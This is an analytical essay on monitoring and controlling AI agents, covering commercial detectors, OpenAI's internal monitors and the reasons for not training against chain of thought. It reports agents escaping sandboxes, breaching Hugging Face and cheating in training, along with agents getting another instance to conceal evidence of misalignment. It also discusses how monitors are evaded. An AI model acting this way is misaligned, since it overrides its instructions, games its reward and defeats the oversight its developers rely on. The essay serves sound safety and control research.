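Most companies start with observability, which means keeping logs and traces that show what an agent did. An ordinary security log records that a program started or a file changed. OpenAI (2026) also logs the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, and each approval or refusal, so its security staff can work out why Codex acted. After an alert, an AI system reads these logs first and helps staff separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from serious cases. OpenAI also uses the logs to see which tools its staff have adopted and how often the sandbox interrupts them.

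Other products control what the agent can do. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a policy check between the agent and its tools. The check can allow the agent to read a live database, require a person's approval before the agent changes it, and block deletions. The agent also has scoped credentials, which work only for the systems and actions it needs, so any other action fails regardless of the model's output.

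Approval queues send risky actions to a person. Assaraf says that requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents, because they couldn't investigate without permission. His company now asks for approval only when an action is irreversible or could affect many systems.

Survey estimates of how common these tools are vary widely. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 89% of 1,340 respondents had some observability for their agents, and 62% could inspect individual steps. Elastic found that 85% of organisations planned to monitor their language-model applications but only 8% had finished setting this up. Both companies sell observability software. LangChain counted any form of observability and drew 63% of its respondents from the technology industry, which probably explains much of the difference.

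### Snowflake's two-stage detector

A trajectory classifier is a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. In October 2026, Snowflake, a cloud data storage and analysis company, announced one called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. Snowflake already uses it on its own agents and plans to offer customers a preview through its gateway. All the test results below are Snowflake's own.

Snowflake gives the example of an agent that starts investigating an outage with approved diagnostics, then moves on to attacking another system. A single command might look like routine troubleshooting, so the detector needs access to what came before it.

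Software first removes sensitive information, such as access keys and users' identities, and splits long sessions into overlapping parts. A cheap model then screens each trajectory. If it finds something suspicious, a stronger reasoning model examines the trajectory with more context, including the user's role and permissions. Both models return a decision, the evidence for it, a short explanation and a confidence score. If a model fails or returns an unreadable answer, the system records an error rather than treating the session as harmless.

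In a three-week trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to test security by attacking systems. The detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. This suggests context can prevent false alarms. But a detector that never raised an alert would have had the same result, so the trial provides no evidence about how many real attacks the detector would catch.

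A second trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from engineers doing ordinary work. The detector flagged three people. In one case, an agent had stopped a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were doing software development that resembled network scanning.

Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt*, another version of the announcement, gives less flattering results from a review of 610 flagged sessions. Reviewers confirmed 21 as dangerous, found that 561 were authorised work and left 28 open. So 3.4% of the flags were confirmed as correct, and that share would rise to about 8% if all the open cases proved dangerous. Snowflake warns that these figures do not measure accuracy in production. They also don't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed, because reviewers saw only the sessions it had flagged.

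Snowflake now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2%, or at most 36. If 92% of those were authorised work, as in the review, about 33 would be false alarms. Checking all 36 at 15 minutes each would take nine hours a day. The current detector may do better, since Snowflake is using the review to improve it.

### Why ordinary security could help control spread

Control needs many of the same parts as ordinary security. To stop agents from leaking customer data, a company needs a way to block actions, a record of what the agents did and someone to respond. These parts are also useful if an agent leaks data deliberately. Installing them takes time, because the company has to connect each agent, agree on its permissions and decide who answers alerts. After that, adding a check for hostile behaviour may take little more than new instructions for the monitor.

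A company that uses Snowflake's gateway might already have much of the infrastructure for control. According to Snowflake, the gateway checks tool calls before they run, logs them in the customer's own account and can stop an agent that exceeds its budget. Snowflake also plans to have the gateway choose between models by cost, accuracy and speed. A company could adapt this routing for trusted fallback.

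Ideas also move between control research and commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on monitors that need little compute, cites a 2023 control proposal that combined weak trusted models, strong untrusted models and human reviewers. It traces the underlying idea of a cascade to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, so the control proposal adapted an older engineering method.

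Better supervision can also lead companies to use more agents. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* reports that many teams require observability before wider rollout, so monitoring probably speeds up deployment at cautious companies. But many others deploy agents without waiting for it. Sekuj, in *New Monte Carlo Research*, reports that two-thirds of organisations release agents before they are ready to support them.

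### What buyers do not ask for

The objection to relying on this market is that buyers mostly want protection from accidents and outsiders. Gartner expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection (planted instructions). These attacks can succeed even if the agent has no harmful goal of its own.

A vendor may therefore have no commercial reason to test its product against an agent that is itself the adversary. Snowflake states that its current detector focuses on people who misuse agents for cyberattacks and is "not designed as a general-purpose misalignment detector". The other version of its announcement gives more weight to agents that exceed their task, and some of the confirmed cases involved such agents. Still, an agent that misread its instructions is very likely easier to catch than one that is trying to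 look obedient. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), lists identifying deceptive behaviour among the unsolved problems.

Commercial tests can still be adversarial. Assaraf's company tries prompt injections, disguised commands and several routes to the same forbidden result, and a test succeeds only if the action has no outside effect and leaves a full record. These tests give good evidence about a fixed rule but weaker evidence about a classifier, which has to recognise harm from context. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that AI laboratories take this possibility more seriously in their own monitoring.

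The objection is therefore weaker against scoped credentials and blocking points than against classifiers, because the first two work the same way whatever the agent intends. The danger of false confidence is greatest when a manager sees a high catch rate for accidents and assumes it also applies to sabotage.

Guardrails can give false confidence even about accidents. In IT Brew's *Agentic AI*, Arnav Garg of the security company Rubrik discusses several failures, including one in which an agent erased an entire environment. He argues that even the best conversational guardrails would not have helped, because the failures were in the tools, configuration and network. Rubrik also has products to sell, but his point is sound, because a filter on what an agent says does not limit what its credentials let it do.

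### What Apollo Research offers

A product built by safety researchers could meet part of this objection. Apollo Research, which tested auto mode for Anthropic, launched a monitor for coding agents called Watcher in February 2026. The company offers an enterprise version and a free one, which it announced in *Watcher is now self-serve*. The sales pitch is about exposed credentials and deleted projects, but the threats listed in the company's *Announcing Watcher Live* also include agents that turn off logging or start other agents outside the monitor's view.

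Watcher Live checks actions before they run. Out of 10,000 actions in Apollo's own work, fixed rules settle about 5,500. A cheap model examines the other 4,500 and sends about 600 to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. Fewer than 10 are blocked.

The models score each action from 1 to 10 for loss of control, and the default setting blocks actions that score 6 or more. The score reflects both damage to systems and evidence that the agent no longer follows the user's wishes. For example, creating an unmonitored agent with broad permissions scores 8 even if that agent has not yet damaged anything. Scoring actions this way is closer to AI control than a rule that reacts only to visible harm.

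On synthetic attacks, the default version caught 92.9% of high-severity actions and blocked none of the benign ones. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Apollo Research chose the models and thresholds that did best on its own tests. Strong language models also produced most of the severity labels, after Apollo compared their judgments with just over 100 labels from a human researcher.

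Apollo made these attacks by inserting harmful steps into records of real coding sessions. It found this more useful than the usual AI control test environments, which are simpler and probably understate how often attacks would succeed in real work. Commercial monitoring can therefore help control research by supplying realistic data, if customers agree to share it.

Watcher's default models would not automatically count as trusted in a control setting. The first comes from OpenAI and the second from Anthropic, the same companies whose coding agents Watcher supervises. Using models from two developers does not solve this, because Watcher stops an action only if a fixed rule blocks it or both models flag it. Customers can choose other models, and enterprise customers can have Apollo connect models that they host themselves.

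There is little public evidence that companies have adopted Watcher. SiliconANGLE (2026) named Apollo as one of four partners on a new AI gateway from Tailscale, a networking company. Apollo's announcements of the free version and of Watcher Live give no number of users or customers. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk* reports that Apollo tested Codex Auto-review for OpenAI in September 2026 and found vulnerabilities. Apollo's pilots show only that leading laboratories value its expertise.

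### What monitoring costs

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the often-cited figure that real-time classifiers can raise the cost of running a model by over 20%. This figure comes from the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at 23.7% for the old version and about 1% for the new one, a reduction Srikumar and Nguyen also mention.

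Anthropic first made the classifier more accurate by having it read each answer together with the question, which raised computation by 50%. It then added a first stage, called a probe, that needs little computation because it uses numbers Claude has already computed while producing its answer. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go to the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, reports that it uses 40 times less computation than the version without the probe. If the 50% increase was relative to the original 23.7%, that version would have added about 36%, and a fortieth of this is 0.9%, which fits Anthropic's estimate.

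| Monitor | Added running cost | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, first version | 23.7% | Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | About 1% | Refused 0.05% of harmless requests |
| Watcher Live, default | 3–5% | 6–8% more waiting time |
| Watcher Live, Lite version | 1–3% | 8–12% more waiting time |

The 1% figure may not carry over to agents. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous requests and answers, while an agent monitor has to judge actions against a long task. Outside companies also can't read Claude's internal computations, so they need a separate model like those in Watcher. OpenAI monitors all tool-based use of Astra, its most capable model, for signs of misalignment, and *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the compute required as significant.

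Even a few per cent is more than most companies seem to spend now. Gartner estimated that less than 1% of companies' budgets for AI agents goes to "guardian agents", its term for products that supervise other agents, and expected the share to reach 5–7% by 2028 (IT Brew (2026)). The comparison is rough because Watcher's percentages are shares of the cost of running the agents, while a full budget also includes other expenses.

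Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank cannot practically log every model call and reasoning step, though they don't estimate what this would cost. They suggest more detailed logging for high-risk work, and point out that network engineers often record only one packet in 1,000. Sampling like this works better for reliability than for control. If a fault affects 1% of a million actions, a sample of one in 1,000 will contain about ten examples, but if an agent takes only ten harmful actions, the sample has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

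Some companies also object to AI developers storing their data. In August 2026, Anthropic was keeping business customers' data from its strongest models for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was testing an alternative that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Snowflake helped design this system and plans to let its detector use the signals. A customer could then combine them with its own, more detailed logs.

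Staff time may be the hardest cost to reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of people who work in security operations centres experience burnout, and many of the alerts they handle are false. Better context can reduce false alerts, as it did in Snowflake's first trial, but lowering the alert threshold to catch more sabotage would increase them again.

### Which parts carry over

The checklist covers the products described above. A company that bought all of them would still have to run the tests in the last rows itself or pay an organization like Apollo to run them.

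| Component | Does it carry over to control? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking point between agent and tools | Unchanged | Make sure every route to the tools passes through it |
| Scoped credentials, sandboxes and network limits | Unchanged | Keep the agent from changing its own permissions |
| Traces and logs | Unchanged if complete and out of the agent's reach | Replace sampling with full records for high-risk work |
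| Approval queue | With alteration | Send weak signs of serious harm to trained reviewers with time to investigate |
| Trajectory classifier | With alteration | Look for harmful aims of the agent's own as well as misuse by people |
| Model behind the monitor | With alteration | Choose one that the company has reason to trust |
| Routing between models | With alteration | Switch on suspicion as well as on cost and quality |
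| Automatic stop for runaway agents | With alteration | Trigger it on danger as well as on spending |
| Tests in which a red team plays the agent | Missing | Run them on the company's own tasks and permissions |
| Miss rate for deliberate sabotage | Missing | Measure it at a false alarm rate that reviewers can handle |
| Plan for a confirmed case of sabotage | Missing | Decide in advance when to withdraw the model and recheck its past work |

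## Control measures that do not raise task success

Tests in which a red team plays a hostile agent cost money and do not help any agent finish its work, which may be why commercial products leave them out. Reading an agent's finished session for signs of misconduct has the same drawbacks, but OpenAI does this on a very large scale with the coding agents its own staff use.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

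OpenAI described the monitor for its internal coding agents in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), these agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some company systems, read the code and documentation behind the safeguards, and in some cases try to change those safeguards.

The monitor runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reads the whole conversation, including all messages, tool calls and their outputs, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and people see only the sessions that look suspicious.

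In five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised a moderate alert, many of them because OpenAI's own testers had provoked the behaviour. If the total was 20 million, one session in 20,000 raised an alert. The alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which covers cases such as coherent scheming.

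The monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. With 20 million sessions, up to 20,000 would have gone unmonitored, which is 20 times the number that raised an alert. This gap hardly matters for finding common faults, but it could matter a lot if an agent could choose where to misbehave.

The lack of highest-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would catch such cases, and OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's false negative rate on real traffic. If a monitor catches each serious incident independently with probability c, the chance that it misses all of k incidents is (1 − c)^k. If there were four incidents and c were 50%, it would miss all four about 6% of the time, so more than four undetected incidents would be unlikely. If there were 28 incidents and c were only 10%, it would miss all 28 about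 5% of the time.

IT Brief UK also reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as some they had not. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report only what they notice. In a separate test, the monitor performed perfectly when agents tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects.

### What a late review can still improve

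A review that starts after a session has ended cannot improve that session's result, because the agent has already written the code and run its commands. If agents complete 70% of their tasks without the review, they still complete 70% with it, and the company running them also pays for the review. The small critic that Gandhi and colleagues trained could raise success rates because it gave advice while the agent still had steps left.

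Late review can still improve later tasks. In one session, an agent denied access tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a compliant method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less common but did not stop.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to do better. Customers would value that improvement, so some of this safety work probably raised quality too.

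In one of these incidents, an agent succeeded at its task while breaking the rules. It was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post results only on Slack. It found a significant improvement, then spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the result on GitHub. Other participants used the method in several later record submissions. An evaluator who looked only at the research would have counted the run as a success, and stopping the agent from publishing would not have improved the research.

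OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the session in real time and can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This can prevent damage that a later review would find only after it had happened, but false alarms interrupt useful work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replay is only a rough check because the model did not always repeat its original behaviour.

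### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. The 99.9% coverage reported in March applied only to coding traffic.

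OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The table compares the new system with the coding monitor.

| | Coding monitor, March 2026 | Expanded monitoring, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all use of Astra with tools |
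| First check | GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the finished session | Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token |
| Further checks | People review suspicious sessions | Automated investigators examine the actions and reasoning, and alert staff |
| Target time for an alert | 30 minutes after the session ends | 30 minutes after the system detects a concern |
| Response to the most serious alerts | Human investigation | Staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

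By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. At this rate, a research group that monitored everything with a fixed supply of computing power could do only 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It says that meeting the new security standards came at great cost and delayed frontier research. In the short run, then, these control measures slowed capabilities research.

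OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitors would probably do worse on future incidents, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this one. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misconduct in one trajectory is not the same as raising useful alerts across millions. His concern is reasonable, because with 20 million sessions in five months, flagging 0.1% of harmless sessions would produce about 130 false alarms a day. If each took half an hour to dismiss, that would be 65 hours of work every day. The coding monitor raised far fewer alerts, but research runs may contain much more unusual behaviour.

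### Preparing for a hostile agent

Natural examples of an agent trying to defeat its monitor are rare, so control researchers have people, or a model instructed to misbehave, play the hostile agent. The researchers then count how often the monitor misses the misconduct. OpenAI considers such tests necessary for measuring what its coding monitor misses.

If a monitor catches all 300 attacks in such a test, its true miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. A more capable agent might find other kinds of attack, so the result does not set a limit on the danger. To address this, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models act as red teams and continuously test whether its research systems can contain them.

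Collusion is a different danger, in which a monitor recognises the agent's misconduct but does not report it. This is a particular concern when monitor and agent are copies of the same model. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models, and reports that incidents at OpenAI included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to attack an outside company but continued after another agent posted its approval. Other agents refused to take part, so agents with the same training do not always cooperate in misconduct.

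A second monitor helps only if it catches bad sessions that the first one misses, and the same is true of checkers that judge correctness. But a monitor might also deliberately withhold what it finds, which engineers do not usually have to worry about with a correctness checker. To guard against this, a company needs at least one trusted model among its monitors. It can also plant known violations and check whether a monitor is more lenient towards copies of itself.

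Isolating agents from networks can limit the damage when monitoring fails. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes running high-risk code in virtual machines, with separate network controls around each sandbox and around the cluster. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

Isolation can make agents less useful, because they may be unable to look up documentation or install software. OpenAI had given its isolated agents access to an internal service for installing software, and the agents escaped isolation through it. But isolation also helps engineers test models, because a model without internet access cannot search online for the answers.

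Detecting misconduct helps only if someone acts on it. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The tests continued, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems two weeks later. In early July, the agents had also caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how extensively the agents had been communicating.

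OpenAI is now specifying which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers an alert. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on guidelines that OpenAI published in September, adds that a colleague must look for flaws in the safety case for a training run and write a report. Any of the senior leaders reviewing the case can veto the run.

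Much of this is ordinary incident response, but misconduct by a model differs from misconduct by an employee because copies of the model are likely to share the same fault. OpenAI therefore restricted access to the weights (learned numbers) of the model mainly responsible for the incident, and stopped training and running models derived from it.

### Why safety researchers avoid training on the monitor

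An engineer with a good monitor would naturally want to use its score in training, as developers already do with critics. Safety researchers warn that this can teach a model to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. Suppose cheating on a task adds b to the model's reward, and the monitor subtracts a penalty λ when it catches the cheating, which it does with probability d. On average, cheating increases the reward when

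b > λ · d

For example, let b be 0.5 and λ be 1. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a model that cheats loses 0.4 points on average, so training discourages cheating. But if the model learns a way to cheat that the monitor catches only 30% of the time, it gains 0.2 points on average, so training encourages that kind of cheating. Alerts could fall in both cases, so the developer could not tell from the number of alerts whether the model had become more honest.

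Training on the chain of thought is especially risky because a model can change what it writes there without changing what it does. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models often stated very openly that they planned to cheat. It warned that strong, direct supervision of the chain of thought could teach them to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that the company's automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

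OpenAI still trains models on their conduct. After the Hugging Face incident, it expanded its use of graders that score how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders can reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. The policy lets OpenAI penalize bad actions while keeping the model's private reasoning available as evidence.

The rule has been hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models. One was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had chosen as its coding monitor. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour) but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating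 inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake in training that affected three models, exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, also reviewed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the added concern about deploying these models. Letting the graders see the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

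However, a small effect could have escaped both checks. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and received a lower reward each time, this would affect only about 15 attempts per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). But training runs are so large that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood Research puts the probability of this kind of suppression at about 3%. Even then, it expects that the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to take a harmful action. Losing early evidence that the model had bad goals would be the greater problem.

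Keeping the chain of thought away from graders may also not be enough. The review points out that training on a model's final answers can change how it reasons, and that new models may learn from the outputs of older ones whose reasoning was already less revealing. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until the monitor stops raising alerts may also select a model that the monitor cannot read, even if the monitor's score never enters the reward. A separate monitor that plays no part in these adjustments would provide some check.

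An engineer would usually see a falling number of alerts as an improvement, but a control researcher may worry that the agent has learned to evade detection. METR found some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. It partly credited this visibility to OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to hide them, and it could not rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

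Making a model easier to monitor can also require more computation. In December 2025, OpenAI found that a smaller model using more reasoning could match a larger model using little, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A company interested only in task success would have no reason to use the extra computation.

### When catching cheating improves an agent

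Detecting misconduct can still help developers build better agents, because cheating distorts both measurement and training. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct agent scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

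| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Leaving out the cheating attempts does not solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. But a developer with no way to detect cheating might have believed the highest estimate and concluded that a new training method was far more effective than it was.

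In training, undetected cheating has the same effect as a verifier that accepts wrong answers. If a model honestly solves 30% of its tasks and cheats successfully on another 10%, a quarter of its rewarded attempts reinforce cheating. If a monitor catches 80% of the cheating and the developer withholds those rewards, the share falls to about 6%.

OpenAI describes an agent that cheated during training that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. The agent's task was to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. The reward made cheating more likely and gave the model little reason to learn the task. OpenAI found the cheating by having monitors review the chains of thought from past training runs.

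Monitoring can also reveal bad tasks. In the cybersecurity test, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board before and during the attack. Removing or repairing impossible tasks saves computation and gives agents less reason to look for forbidden workarounds.

A developer can get much of this benefit without penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought. Engineers can use the monitor's findings to identify faulty tasks or graders and repair them before the next training run. Repeated repairs may still favour misconduct that the monitor misses, but training does not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

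### Counterparts in fraud detection and insider-threat work

Most of these measures are less unusual when compared with security practices than with software quality practices. Banks and other large organisations already have to plan for people with legitimate access who may try to hide what they are doing.

| Measure | Benefit to ordinary engineering | Closest security practice | What differs for AI control |
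|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the session | Finds faults to fix in later versions | Auditing past transactions | The monitor can read the agent's written reasoning |
| Hostile testing | Little, except against outside attackers | Hiring testers to attack a company's systems | The agent may become more capable than the testers |
| Guarding against collusion | Different checkers may catch different mistakes | Requiring two people to approve a payment | The agent and monitor may be copies of one model |
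| Network isolation | Limits accidents and makes tests more reliable | Limiting each employee's access | Agents can search for weaknesses continuously and share them |
| Planned response | Speeds up recovery from failures | Incident response | Other copies may have the same fault |
| Keeping the chain of thought out of training rewards | Preserves evidence for finding faulty tasks | Keeping fraud-detection rules secret | The developer trains the agent it is trying to monitor |

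Isolation and incident response have the closest counterparts in ordinary security, and a company can adopt most of these measures from its existing security work. Hostile testing also has a long history in security, although its results become less informative as agents become more capable than the testers. Measures against collusion have a weaker counterpart in the rule that two people must approve a payment. That rule works because the two people have separate interests and each risks punishment, but neither may be true of two copies of a model.

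Keeping the chain of thought out of training rewards is the measure that differs most from ordinary practice. A bank hides its detection rules from fraudsters, but it does not train the fraudsters. The nearest engineering equivalent is a test set that developers keep out of training so that it remains a fair measure. Developers can still train on similar examples, though, whereas OpenAI's rule excludes a whole kind of evidence from the reward, even when using that evidence might make the agent appear better behaved.

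## Does publishing control research speed up AI capabilities?

Publishing a control measure could speed up AI development even if the measure never helps an agent finish a task, because a company might learn something useful from the paper. The size of this effect depends on when the company would have had the idea without the paper. The paper brings the idea forward by one month if the company would have had it a month later, and not at all if the company was already using it.

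Keeping a result private would not necessarily prevent it from speeding up capabilities. Control researchers want AI companies to use their safeguards, and these companies are also the most able to turn a useful idea into a more capable system. Sharing the work only with them would keep most of the safety benefit but also most of the risk.

### The case for avoiding capability externalities

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that safety research should not reduce some risks by increasing others, as it does when it brings powerful AI closer. Their list of general capabilities includes reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. They wanted researchers to measure how a safety method affects these capabilities instead of relying on intuition.

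In one of Hendrycks and Woodside's examples, image classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary photographs also tend to be better at detecting unusual images, which is a safety property. A researcher could therefore improve the safety score just by building a better classifier. But on the trend they plotted, even a perfect classifier would reach an AUC of only about 0.88 at detecting unusual images. Going further would take a method that improves detection by more than the trend predicts, which is the kind of progress they wanted safety researchers to pursue.

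Much of control research seems to pass this test. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves list AI watchdogs and filters for power-seeking actions among the systems that could restrain a dangerous AI. Tests with a hostile agent and checks for collusion don't make agents better at their work. A more accurate general-purpose verifier is harder to judge, because it helps choose between attempts and can also improve training.

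Hendrycks and Woodside also considered whether even pure safety research could indirectly speed up AI, because companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe. They thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and pointed out that the same worry would count against discussing the dangers of AI at all. That judgement was reasonable in 2022, but it is less well supported now that companies have paused models for misconduct.

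### An attempt to measure the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put each benchmark on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination explained 70.8% of the variation. Each model's capabilities score is then

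capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

where B is the table of scaled scores and PC₁ holds the weights. Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

Scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. Capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%, so this measure barely distinguished the preference benchmarks from capability tests. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, but add that a low correlation does not make a safety benchmark good.

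These figures describe benchmarks and don't measure the effects of publishing research. A method could raise a model's score on a benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities without making the model more capable in other ways. Work on an uncorrelated benchmark could also produce a technique that capabilities researchers find useful.

Applying the test to control would take some care, because a monitor has to keep up with the agent it is watching. Suppose researchers tested many models as monitors and measured how much planted sabotage each one caught. Stronger models would probably catch more, so the correlation with capability would be high. But if the next generation of models catches 10 percentage points more of today's sabotage and also produces sabotage that is harder to catch, the overseers may be no safer. The test should therefore pair each monitor with agents as far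 ahead of it in capability as the agents it would oversee in practice.

Researchers could learn more about the externality by directly testing an agent with and without a control method, both on ordinary tasks and in tests where the agent attempts sabotage. A method that catches more sabotage without changing the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks would pass Hendrycks and Woodside's test. The experiment still would not show whether a company would have discovered the method anyway.

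### RLHF as a precedent

The closest precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the first model for outputs that the second scores highly. Safety researchers developed much of the method for language models, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He made what he called a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who most accelerated AI in that period, but not among the top 10. He put his effect at a few tenths of a percent of progress, which may have brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

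Christiano gave several reasons to expect a small effect. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, they are not trying to accelerate it, and each extra person working on a problem adds less than the last. He also thought others would have developed RLHF as it became more useful. Holding it back might have made people underestimate AI for longer and led to faster, more abrupt progress later.

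A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF because he saw no other substantial difference from GPT-3. Among other laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, had built its own RLHF system.

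Christiano answered that RLHF had brought only a modest improvement over ordinary training on good examples. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was designed for conversation and easy for the public to use, and that people had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, apparently also his, argues that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway.

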